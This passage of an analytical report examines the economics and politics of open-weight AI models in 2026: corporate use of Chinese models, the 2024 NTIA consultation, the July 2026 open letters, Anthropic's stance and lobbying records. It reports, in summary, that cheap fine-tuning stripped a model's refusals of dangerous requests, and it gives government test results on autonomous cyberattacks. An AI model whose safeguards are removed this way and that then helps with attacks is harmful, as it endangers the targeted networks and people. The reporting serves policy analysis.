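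DoorDash still uses closed models, however. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test* describes a tool for checking the company's code that sends simple work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and difficult work to Anthropic's Fable 5. In DoorDash's own tests, this pair did better than the two Anthropic models it had used before, and cost less. A company that divides its work this way would lose money if open models vanished and would also suffer if it lost its closed supplier, so it has little reason to side with either.

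Such use is hard to trace. Airbnb and DoorDash had neither paid a Chinese developer nor made a commercial agreement with one, so there were no invoices or contracts to find. A company can also download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy. Cursor's customers learned where Composer 2 came from only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

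The chairmen compare the spread of these models with that of network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later spent $5 billion to help carriers remove and replace. DoorDash's evidence only partly fits the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one Chinese model, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but said it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately. Software is easier to replace than radio masts, as long as the company knows which model it is running.

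The use of Chinese models by these three companies doesn't establish how common the practice is. Airbnb had already spoken publicly about Qwen, and the committees wrote to DoorDash 25 days after its co-founder posted about Kimi. The committees call their cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", and companies that use Chinese models without saying so publicly were less likely to be included.

### Who keeps the money

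When a firm moves a task from a closed model to an open one, the money it saves can become its own profit, a lower price for its customers, or income for someone further down the supply chain. The developer of the open model gets little of it at first. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to the model's owner, so owners must be counting on later returns. The House committees report that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses while receiving support from state funds and subsidised computing. If so, investors and taxpayers in China are paying for part of Airbnb's savings. This may not last, and the committees note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

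Hosts do not seem to make much money from open models either. In September 2025, 16 hosts sold access to DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, and open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, although the relationship was loose. By contrast, the five outlets selling Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 4 all charged the same price. The open models of the ten largest developers on OpenRouter also brought in only $142,000 in the week of 14 September, compared with $4.2 million for their closed models. A large cloud company can still profit from open models by selling storage and other services to the same customers, but OpenRouter's figures would not include that revenue.

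Chip makers have put real effort into open models. One of the main ways to run these models is llama.cpp, a free program that works on ordinary computers. Georgi Gerganov wrote it in 2023 so that people could use Meta's first Llama model without an expensive Nvidia chip. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) examined 7,681 accepted changes to the program's code up to March 2026 and worked out the contributors' employers from email addresses and online profiles. Individuals with no company behind them made roughly 65% of the changes in the early months and about 30% by 2026. The code for Nvidia's chips has received about 800 changes, for Apple's about 420, for Intel's about 280 and for Huawei's about 130. In February 2026 the founding team, which maintains the program, joined Hugging Face, the main distributor of open models.

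Lee, Li and Widder conclude that hardware makers and Hugging Face have gained control over local use, while model owners and individual volunteers do the work of making each model run. They add that code changes do not measure revenue. Changes to the code for Nvidia's chips are also not necessarily made by Nvidia's staff, because anyone who owns such a chip may want to improve that code. Still, Apple, Intel and Qualcomm sell few chips for AI data centres, and a model that runs on a laptop or phone gives people a reason to buy the hardware these companies do sell. Because their hardware complements local models, we would expect these companies to support such models.

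How much cheap models increase hardware sales is uncertain. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. If the same pattern held when prices fell, a drop from $1.86 to $0.23 would raise use by just 11% to 15%, a modest gain for chip makers. But the study compares different models, and the expensive ones are usually better, so this estimate must understate how much more customers would buy if the same model became cheaper.

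Firms that use the most tokens probably save the most by switching to open models, although defenders of open release often present small firms as the main winners. No study has sorted the savings by size of firm. At the average prices of summer 2025, a firm that uses 100 million tokens a month would save $163 a month, which would not pay for the hours an engineer spends testing the new model. A firm that uses 100 billion would save $163,000. Unlike DoorDash, a ten-person company usually cannot afford a research team with its own test for comparing models. The exceptions are small firms whose whole product runs on AI. *Chinesische große Sprachmodelle erobern internationale Unternehmen* (2026), an article on a Chinese state news site, cites the American start-up Lindy, which moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June 2026 and, according to its chief executive, saved millions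 of dollars. Such a company may gain more, relative to its size, than any chip maker, and in theory it should be a keen defender of open release.

### Who pays when models are misused

Firms that run open models keep the savings or pass them on to customers, while misuse can harm anybody. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's biggest banks and other financial institutions. The chairmen of the House committees, citing public reports, say that the attacker used an open-source tool from China powered by a DeepSeek model. It is unclear whether the model's open release made the attack possible. DeepSeek sells access to its models as well as publishing them, so the attacker may not have needed the weights, and the attack might also have succeeded with a different model.

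The evidence is firmer on what open models can do than on what they have done. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Z.AI, which the committees call Zhipu, could produce complete cyberattacks by itself. It put the model on a par with Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Z.AI and might benefit from alarm about it, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a competitor, also called the model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. By the committees' account, about $4,400 was enough to cut the share of dangerous requests the model refused from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

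Nagle and Yue's $24.8 billion figure includes only the money that AI buyers would save directly. It leaves out externalities, the costs that fall on people outside a transaction, such as the losses of a breached bank and its customers. In theory, such victims stay quiet because each has a small stake, but banks are an exception because they are few, rich and already well organised. If attacks on them continue, banks could become a strong lobby for limits on open release, although they could also save money by using open models themselves.

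Companies that adopt open models also face risks. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company that builds such code into its product may pass the weakness on to customers who never chose the model. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, as saying that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the start. DoorDash's tests of code quality suggest that some firms do check, at least for faults that would hurt them.

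### What download counts and company interviews cannot show

A single downloaded copy of a model can do any amount of work. Airbnb could in principle serve 80,000 exchanges a day from one download of Qwen, while a student might download a dozen models and run none of them. A host that downloads a model once may sell it to thousands of firms. Download shares therefore reflect hobbyists and developers, who download many models, more than businesses. They also don't show why anyone downloaded a model.

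Interviews can reveal a purpose, but the people answering have reasons to distort it. A chief executive who boasts online about saving millions wants to impress investors, but the same person has strong reason to understate the company's reliance on Chinese models before a congressional committee that disapproves of them. Companies also find it hard to say what they would have done otherwise. DoorDash's six months, for example, is an estimate for a change it has not yet had to make.

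## Consultation replies and open letters: what companies say

Most of the big AI companies have put their views on open weights in writing. Some did so in early 2024, when a US agency asked whether the government should restrict open models. In July 2026, letters opposing a ban on Chinese open models drew hundreds of signatures. In 2024, open models lagged further behind closed ones, so a closed-model lab could praise them with little risk to its business. By July 2026 the two were competing for the same customers, which gave closed-model labs a financial reason to change their position.

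### The 2024 consultation

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) opened a public consultation in February 2024. In its announcement, *NTIA Solicits Comments on Open-Weight AI Models*, the agency asked how the benefits and risks of published weights compare with those of closed models. It also asked how more openness would affect competition, safety and national security, and whether the government should guide, support or restrict release. Anyone could reply within 30 days.

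NTIA counted 332 written replies. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the number as 362 and summarises 31 of them, 12 from companies and investors and 19 from universities, non-profits and trade associations. The initiative picked replies it found compelling, so its list may not reflect the balance of all the replies.

Every company on the list spoke well of open models, but they asked for different things. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of weights, told NTIA that wide availability of American open models served the national interest, and asked for common risk-assessment standards. IBM wanted the government to preserve the benefits of open innovation. Microsoft wanted a healthy and responsible open-source ecosystem, and wanted officials to consult open-source developers before acting. Google asked for a rigorous assessment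 of benefits and risks, which committed it to little. Databricks, which helps companies build on open models, went furthest, asking the government to allow open weights even for the most capable models and to put legal duties on whoever deploys them.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, told NTIA to be wary of general claims about the dangers of open models, especially from AI companies that wanted protection from competition. Y Combinator, which funds young companies in return for shares, reported that a growing number of start-ups were building on open models.

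OpenAI (2024) explained why a lab might keep its weights private. It had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. In 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 instead of releasing the weights, partly to pay for research and partly so it could cut off people who misused the model. OpenAI gave the example of state-backed hackers whom it and Microsoft had caught using its models. With downloaded weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without being detected.

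OpenAI proposed that any developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model should check it for catastrophic risks before release, whether or not the weights would be public, and that cheaper models should be exempt. It did not ask for a limit on open release as such, but two of its other points would make the check harder for an open model to pass. The developer would have to account for what a malicious user could do by modifying the model, and could not rely on filters that such a user could remove.

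Most of the civil-society groups on the Open Source Initiative's list also favoured openness. Researchers from Stanford and Princeton urged the government to base policy on marginal risk. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes its own models, said restrictions would achieve little relative to their drawbacks. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wanted formal risk categories with thresholds, but also worried that strict rules would concentrate the market. The sharpest opposition came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI and is not on the list. Its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) argued that release is irreversible and that nobody can reliably rule out unexpected abilities even after training. It accepted that the models of 2024 were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe.

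The list has no reply from Anthropic. OpenAI's reply is missing from it too, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic kept silent.

In July 2024 NTIA (2024) recommended that the government not restrict existing open models but monitor them for risks. Officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and restrict access to models if the evidence justified it. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA judged open weights by their marginal risk, as the Stanford and Princeton researchers had urged. The recommendation was close to what most of the groups on the list wanted, but NTIA might have made it without them.

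### What kinds of author bring evidence

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the sources that different commenters cite in such replies. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for consultations on AI and kept the 40 that had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. These consultations, run by ten agencies, had drawn 13,698 comments. The team removed supplementary attachments, files shorter than two pages and near-copies from mass campaigns, leaving 2,664 comments.

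A language model then extracted sentences that cited a source. When tested on a set that the researchers had labelled by hand, it found 90% of such sentences, and 82% of the sentences it extracted did cite a source. The team sorted the commenters into six types and compared how many sources each type cited in a comment of the same length, allowing for organisations that comment often and for differences between consultations.

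| Author | Citations relative to a business |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 |
| Civil-society organisation | 2.32 |
| Government body | 2.15 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 |
| Business | 1.00 |
| Individual | 0.62 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, while businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited laws about three times as often as businesses and government documents about twice as often, but cited no more research than businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms describe their experience while their associations make the legal case. They had expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, but found no reliable difference. Only 38 of the 779 organisations they checked produced 55% of the self-citations, and these included universities and civil-society groups as well as companies.

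Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses are not swamping regulators with technical information through public comments alone. They call businesses "issue advocates", who narrow officials' choices, and civil-society groups "honest brokers", who widen them. The counts don't establish these roles, because the team did not record what each comment asked for, and a group can cite a hundred sources that all support one side. A company may also leave evidence out of a written comment because it can present it to officials in person.

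Regulators' references to comments are also a poor guide to influence. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court.

The comments that the team set aside are relevant to the prediction that diffuse groups will stay quiet. Individuals sent at least 8,327 of the 10,452 files shorter than two pages, far more than companies sent. But many of the short comments were form letters that somebody else had drafted. In the campaign that Tran and colleagues reproduce, people who work in animation protest about copyright and lost jobs, and the text has nothing to do with model weights.

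### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, examined K3 before the weights came out. Their joint report of 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers the model's skill at cyberattacks.

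ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 scored 32%, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at this work, scored 24%. K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running the attacker's own code on the target, for any of the flaws. The best closed models did so for about 20.

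Another test simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | Average step reached, out of 32 | Completed attacks, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not stated |
| Best closed American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once given access. They called the results preliminary, and their simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so a paying customer would have got less help from those models than the scores suggest. Both camps could use these figures, because K3 was well behind the best closed models but could sometimes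 complete an attack, and anyone would soon be able to download it.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* describes reports on 20 July of a revived push within the Trump administration to ban Chinese models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered in 2025 putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use the labs' models. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign developers that copied American models, and the same week the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make K3.

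Moonshot denied it. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that several people doubted there had been enough time for it, since Fable 5 had not been out for long and had been offline for part of that time. The administration was also divided. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) notes that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had publicly championed open-weight models.

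Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had stressed that a developer cannot undo a release. OpenAI's public position at that stage was compatible with either side of the debate. It warned against distillation and asked for a "coherent national framework" for evaluating models, without explaining how that would work. But its spokesperson also said that China's progress was "not an argument against openness", which does not fit the headline's claim that the two labs had united. On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that having more models was a good thing.

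### The letters of 22 and 24 July

Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios on 22 July through the newly formed Little Tech Association. Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, reports that they asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. They warned that a ban would put hundreds of young companies out of business and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. Signatories included Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton.

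Under Olson's theory, small start-ups are unlikely to organise. They may have managed it here because a letter takes almost no money or effort from each of them, and because some members have a larger stake than others. Y Combinator holds shares in thousands of start-ups, and a rise in the price of AI would hurt many of them at once.

The same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called models like Kimi "excellent" and urged the government to embrace them (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*). On Friday 24 July, he used his first post on X to share another letter, addressed to policymakers in general. Fortune (2026) says Nvidia and Microsoft led the letter, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding it.

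The signatories argue that open weights let organisations use cheap, specialised models for routine work, keep them from depending on one supplier, and make developers, cloud companies and chip makers compete. On security, they concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

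The companies ask the government to help with computing power and shared training data, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They defend distillation as an ordinary technique and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying.

The letter mentions neither China nor any Chinese company, and it opposes no particular bill. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) calls it vague enough to read in several ways. Even a company that wanted compulsory testing could sign, because "premature" leaves room for restrictions later. But such a company would hesitate over the signatories' wish to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms", because testing before release is meant to catch harms that have not yet happened.

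### Who signed, and when

Accounts of when OpenAI and Google signed differ, mainly because the list kept growing while reporters were writing. The version of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) published on Friday 24 July lists 25 signatories, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not among them. TechRadar, writing after that version appeared and before Monday 27 July, found OpenAI on the list but not Google. By that Monday, Axios reported that both had joined over the weekend. OpenAI therefore signed between Friday and Sunday, and Google signed after it, no later than Monday. Anthropic never signed. Masnick writes that OpenAI and Google joined days later because news coverage had come to focus on their absence, an account that fits Google better than OpenAI.

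Others in the industry soon signed too. PPC Land (2026) gives 77 signatories in its report on Anthropic's response of 27 July, and Willison counted 235 on 2 August. The final list, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 273. The table sorts them by main source of income, with the counts for the three largest groups rounded.

| Main source of income | Signatories | Examples |
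|---|---|---|
| Applications, software tools and services | about 180 | DoorDash, Replit, SAP |
| Cloud computing and hosting | about 35 | Amazon, CoreWeave, Microsoft |
| Developing models | about 25 | Cohere, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Chips, computers and network equipment | 13 | AMD, Dell, Nvidia |
| None (non-profits and associations) | 12 | Linux Foundation, Mozilla |
| Investment | 10 | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |

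Many firms fit more than one row. The table counts Google as a cloud company and Meta as an application company, although both develop models and earn most of their money from advertising. Some of the start-ups are so new that their business is hard to classify. Someone else might classify a dozen firms differently, but application firms would still make up well over half the list.

The list of signatories largely fits the prediction that heavy users of AI and sellers of complements will back open release, though the absences fit it less well. Of the three American companies that congressional investigators found using Chinese models, DoorDash signed but Airbnb and Anysphere did not. Apple and Qualcomm, whose hardware complements local models, did not sign either, though Intel did. No bank or consumer group signed, as one would expect if they had not yet taken a side. Amazon and Google both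 signed, although they are large investors in Anthropic.

### Anthropic's refusal

Amodei set out Anthropic's position in a post on 27 July, after days of pressure to take a side. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," Anthropic stated, and Amodei called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He described the greater danger as an authoritarian government building stronger AI than the United States and using it for military superiority or repression. He argued that open weights hardly matter to this danger, because the worst case might be a model trained in secret for the Chinese army. The lesser danger is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open-weights models may carry more of this risk than closed ones, but he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American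 businesses.

Amodei instead asked for tighter controls on selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but not about security. The post gives the example of biology, where an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while defenders would need years to protect everyone.

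Critics see the same position as a way to protect Anthropic's income. Masnick argues that the company opposes a ban while trying to outlaw what makes open models good, and points out that it has never released an open-weight model. He describes distillation as a form of learning from others' results, much as Anthropic learned from other people's books. Anthropic took some of those books from a pirate library and later paid a large settlement over them. Masnick also expects restrictions to push developers worldwide towards Chinese tools.

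Others put the charge in financial terms. Sacks warned that rules made in the name of safety could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Axios pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public as free models threatened to turn their product into a commodity. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as alone in defending a business model that Google and OpenAI also depend on. The start-ups made a similar point as customers, warning that a ban would hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI.

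Of Amodei's three measures, only compulsory testing is evidence against a purely commercial motive, because it would also apply to Anthropic's models. The test might still be harder for open models to pass, for the reasons OpenAI gave in 2024. The other two measures would put almost no burden on Anthropic and would hold back its Chinese competitors.

Anthropic's concern predates July. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a *Financial Times* count of official statements, posts and articles from earlier in the year. Five in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. But Anthropic was selling closed models throughout that period, so its concern would have coincided with its commercial interest.

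### What the signatories stood to gain

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, accepts that some of the signatories' concern is genuine but argues that every company speaking against the ban had a business reason. People who run open models could become Nvidia's main buyers, since OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build their own chips. Replit, which makes software for building applications with AI, buys models from other companies, and its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". OpenAI may have feared government control more than competition. It had worked closely with officials before releasing a model in June, weeks after the administration forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and it could not know which company would be next.

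In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist Yoav Artzi extends the charge of self-interest to nearly everyone. He argues that Nvidia gains when many small organisations train and run models, because none of them can afford to design a rival chip. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. Academics support open models because their research depends on them, and Artzi says his own work benefits too. He is also employed by Google DeepMind and deliberately leaves Google out of his analysis.

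Nvidia and its partners reply that the security argument for open models is valid regardless of who makes it. On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, with more than 25 other members, to press for open research and for rules that treat open models as "defensive assets". Nvidia executive Justin Boitano told Axios that open development "produces stronger defense". As an example, Nvidia cited Hugging Face, which used an open model to analyse an attack on its own systems. Nvidia admitted that people can misuse open models, but said that closed models carry the same risks and that the world needs both.

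Some supporters of openness have less commercial interest in it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a serious problem for research. Artzi, though cynical about motives, thinks open models could prevent a few companies from gaining too much power and help people keep their data private. The Hugging Face example is real, but it shows only that an open model was useful after one attack. Amodei and the signatories disagree about whether defenders or attackers gain more overall, which the example doesn't settle.

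Nvidia's behaviour is the clearest surprise for the theory. Nvidia relies on a few closed-model labs for much of its revenue, so it should have been cautious, but it led the campaign. Forlini's explanation would resolve this if Huang expects the labs to buy fewer chips in future. Or Nvidia may have seen little risk in offending the labs, because they have few other sources for the chips they need. Two of the largest labs ended up signing the letter.

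### Two years apart

The main companies' positions changed less than their circumstances did.

| Company | 2024 consultation | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Open American models serve the national interest; set common standards for risk | Signed at launch |
| Microsoft | Encourage a healthy, responsible open ecosystem | Signed at launch and helped lead the letter |
| IBM | Preserve the benefits of open innovation | Signed at launch |
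| Google | Assess benefits and risks rigorously | Signed within about three days |
| OpenAI | Open and closed release both have a place; assess very costly models of either kind | Asked for a national framework, then signed |
| Anthropic | Not on the Open Source Initiative's list | Refused to sign; no ban, but test all highly capable models |
| Nvidia | Not on the Open Source Initiative's list | Signed at launch and helped lead the letter |

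Of the 12 companies and investors whose consultation replies the Open Source Initiative summarised in 2024, 11 signed an open letter in 2026. The exception is Stability AI, which makes image models. The companies and investors were consistent, though the initiative had chosen to summarise replies it liked.

Meta signed the letter in the same year it kept the weights of Muse Spark private, so its stated position stayed the same while its practice changed. It broke no promise, because the letter did not ask anyone to publish anything, but its signature does not reliably indicate what it plans to do.

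OpenAI's public position shifted more. In 2024 it stressed that closed access had let it catch state-backed hackers, and in 2026 it signed a letter calling openness perhaps "one of the most important paths" to safety. OpenAI had also said in 2024 that losing control of the safeguards mattered little for the time being, because even the most capable models were not especially risky, but that this could change. By July 2026 government testers had watched a model that was about to become downloadable complete a simulated attack on a company network. By its 2024 reasoning, OpenAI should have been more cautious about open weights at that point, but that week it signed a letter against restricting them.

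OpenAI's 2024 proposal was also close to Amodei's 2026 proposal. Both included checks on the most capable models, whether open or closed, and exemptions for small developers. Amodei would make the checks compulsory, while OpenAI had only said what developers should do. In July 2026 the two companies looked further apart than their written proposals suggest, because reporters focused on who had signed open letters.

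A signature is weak evidence of belief because signing requires so little of a firm. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 90% of firms that think open release is safe would sign, and that 60% of firms that doubt it would also sign to avoid bad press. An observer who considers belief and doubt equally likely should raise the probability of belief only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, on seeing a signature. If signing had obliged each firm to publish its own best model, perhaps 50% of believers and 5% of doubters would have signed, and a signature would raise the probability to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. OpenAI and Google signed under something like the first set of conditions, and both still kept their leading models closed in December. Amazon, which also signed, publishes the strongest American open-weight model.

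Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter drew days of criticism that a signature would have ended, so it is good evidence that Anthropic really objected to the letter. It doesn't show why, because a company that feared misuse and a company that feared cheap competitors would both have refused. Money spent on lobbying is a costlier signal, but it doesn't show a company's motive either.

Statements against a company's own interest are more revealing. Amodei wrote that a ban on American firms' use of Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, and opposed it anyway. Forlini describes the view as one Amodei had long held, which suggests that it was sincere. But the timing makes the statement somewhat less revealing. Amodei published the post a week after the talk of a ban began, once most of the industry had opposed one and Anthropic's silence had become news, so supporting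 a ban would have put the company at odds with most of its industry.

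## Lobbying records and campaign money

Lobbying costs more than signing an open letter, so a company's lobbying spending is better evidence of how much it cares about a policy. US law requires companies to disclose part of that spending every quarter. Nvidia and Anthropic took opposite sides on the July letter, but their lobbying reports for early 2026 list chip exports several times and never mention published weights.

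### How lobbying disclosure works

Congress created the disclosure system in the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 and tightened it in 2007 and 2018. The law defines a lobbyist as someone who contacts federal officials more than once for a client and spends at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying. A company with its own lobbyists registers once. A lobbying firm must register separately for each client, as BGR Government Affairs did for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Since 2025 the law has exempted organisations that spend no more than $16,000 a quarter on their own lobbying, and firms that earn no more than $3,500 a quarter from a client.

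Lobbying reports are due 20 days after each quarter ends. The filer gives its total spending or income, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and describes the issues it lobbied on in its own words, with any bill numbers. It also lists the chambers and agencies it contacted, the lobbyists' names and any senior government jobs they used to hold. One of Anthropic's lobbyists, for example, was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025.

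Filers don't have to say which side they took or how much they spent on each issue. Nvidia and Anthropic both listed the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would let Congress block exports of advanced chips to China. The filings don't show that Nvidia sells those chips abroad while Anthropic's chief executive wants tighter controls on them. Either entry could represent a single phone call or most of a quarter's work.

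Public comments and published letters do not count as lobbying contacts, so the 2024 consultation replies and the July 2026 open letters would appear in these records only if the companies also approached officials privately.

Totals are not strictly comparable either, because companies can choose among three accounting methods. Nvidia uses one from the tax code, which includes lobbying of state legislatures and appeals to the public but covers fewer executive branch officials. GAO, Congress's audit office, checks compliance by interviewing the lobbyists behind a random sample of reports, most recently 101. These interviews are better at catching wrong amounts than vague descriptions.

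### What the companies spent

The table compares each company's spending in the first half of 2026 with half of its 2024 total. The 2026 figures come from the watchdog group Issue One. The Tech Oversight Project listed those for the first quarter, and those for the second are from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

| Company | 2024, $ million | First half of 2026, $ million | Ratio to half of 2024 |
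|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24.4 | 13.1 | 1.1 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 14.8 | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.3 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | 0.7 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 2.5 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 1.8 | 0.7 (first quarter only) | 1.5 (against a quarter of 2024) |

The table's 2024 figures for Alphabet and Microsoft are calculated from growth rates reported by Raw Story, and OpenAI's is calculated from the growth rate in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Nvidia's figure comes from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* and Andreessen Horowitz's from The American Bazaar. The Meta and Anthropic figures are the totals widely reported at the time.

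Counts of the same company's lobbying spending can differ by a third. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) puts Google's spending at $3.57 million, while Issue One puts Alphabet's at $5.3 million. Alphabet owns other businesses that lobby, such as the robotaxi company Waymo, which may explain some of the gap.

Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft had large lobbying operations before the dispute over open models and have expanded them only modestly. Growth has been steep among companies that were new to federal lobbying. Issue One notes that four years ago Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists.

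Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, or about $1.2 million a quarter, and stayed close to that level in the first half of 2026. The company therefore built up its lobbying during a long argument with the government over chip exports, well before the talk of banning Chinese models in July 2026.

Anthropic's lobbying spending kept rising, from $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, which Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) described as a record for the company, to nearly $2 million in the second. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took two of Anthropic's models offline. This gave the company an urgent reason, unrelated to its competitors' model weights, to hire lobbying help.

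The third quarter, from July to September, was the first to include the open letters. According to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. Those figures imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own reports for those months add up to only $4.4 million. POGO, a non-profit that investigates government, may have added the fees that hired lobbying firms declared, which a company's own total should already include. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). That was slightly less than in the spring, so Meta's spending did not rise during the argument over open weights.

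### What the filings name

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June has 25 entries under its main heading, the computer industry. None of them mentions open-weight or open-source models, though three mention distillation, including one for "Matters related to Export Controls and Distillation" and another for the AI OVERWATCH Act. The company also listed the federal budget and bills on children's safety, military AI and job losses.

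The lobbying entry closest to open release is Anthropic's, which lists the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but it exempted models whose weights were already public, so lobbying on it was not lobbying on open release.

Anthropic was already lobbying on distillation before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for January to March used almost the same words about export controls and distillation and named the same bill, so the company can't have invented its concern in July to answer one competitor. The theory predicted that closed-model labs would seek limits, and a curb on distillation would directly protect a closed-model lab's income, whatever its effect on safety. The filings fit that prediction better than the accusation that Anthropic sought a ban on open weights.

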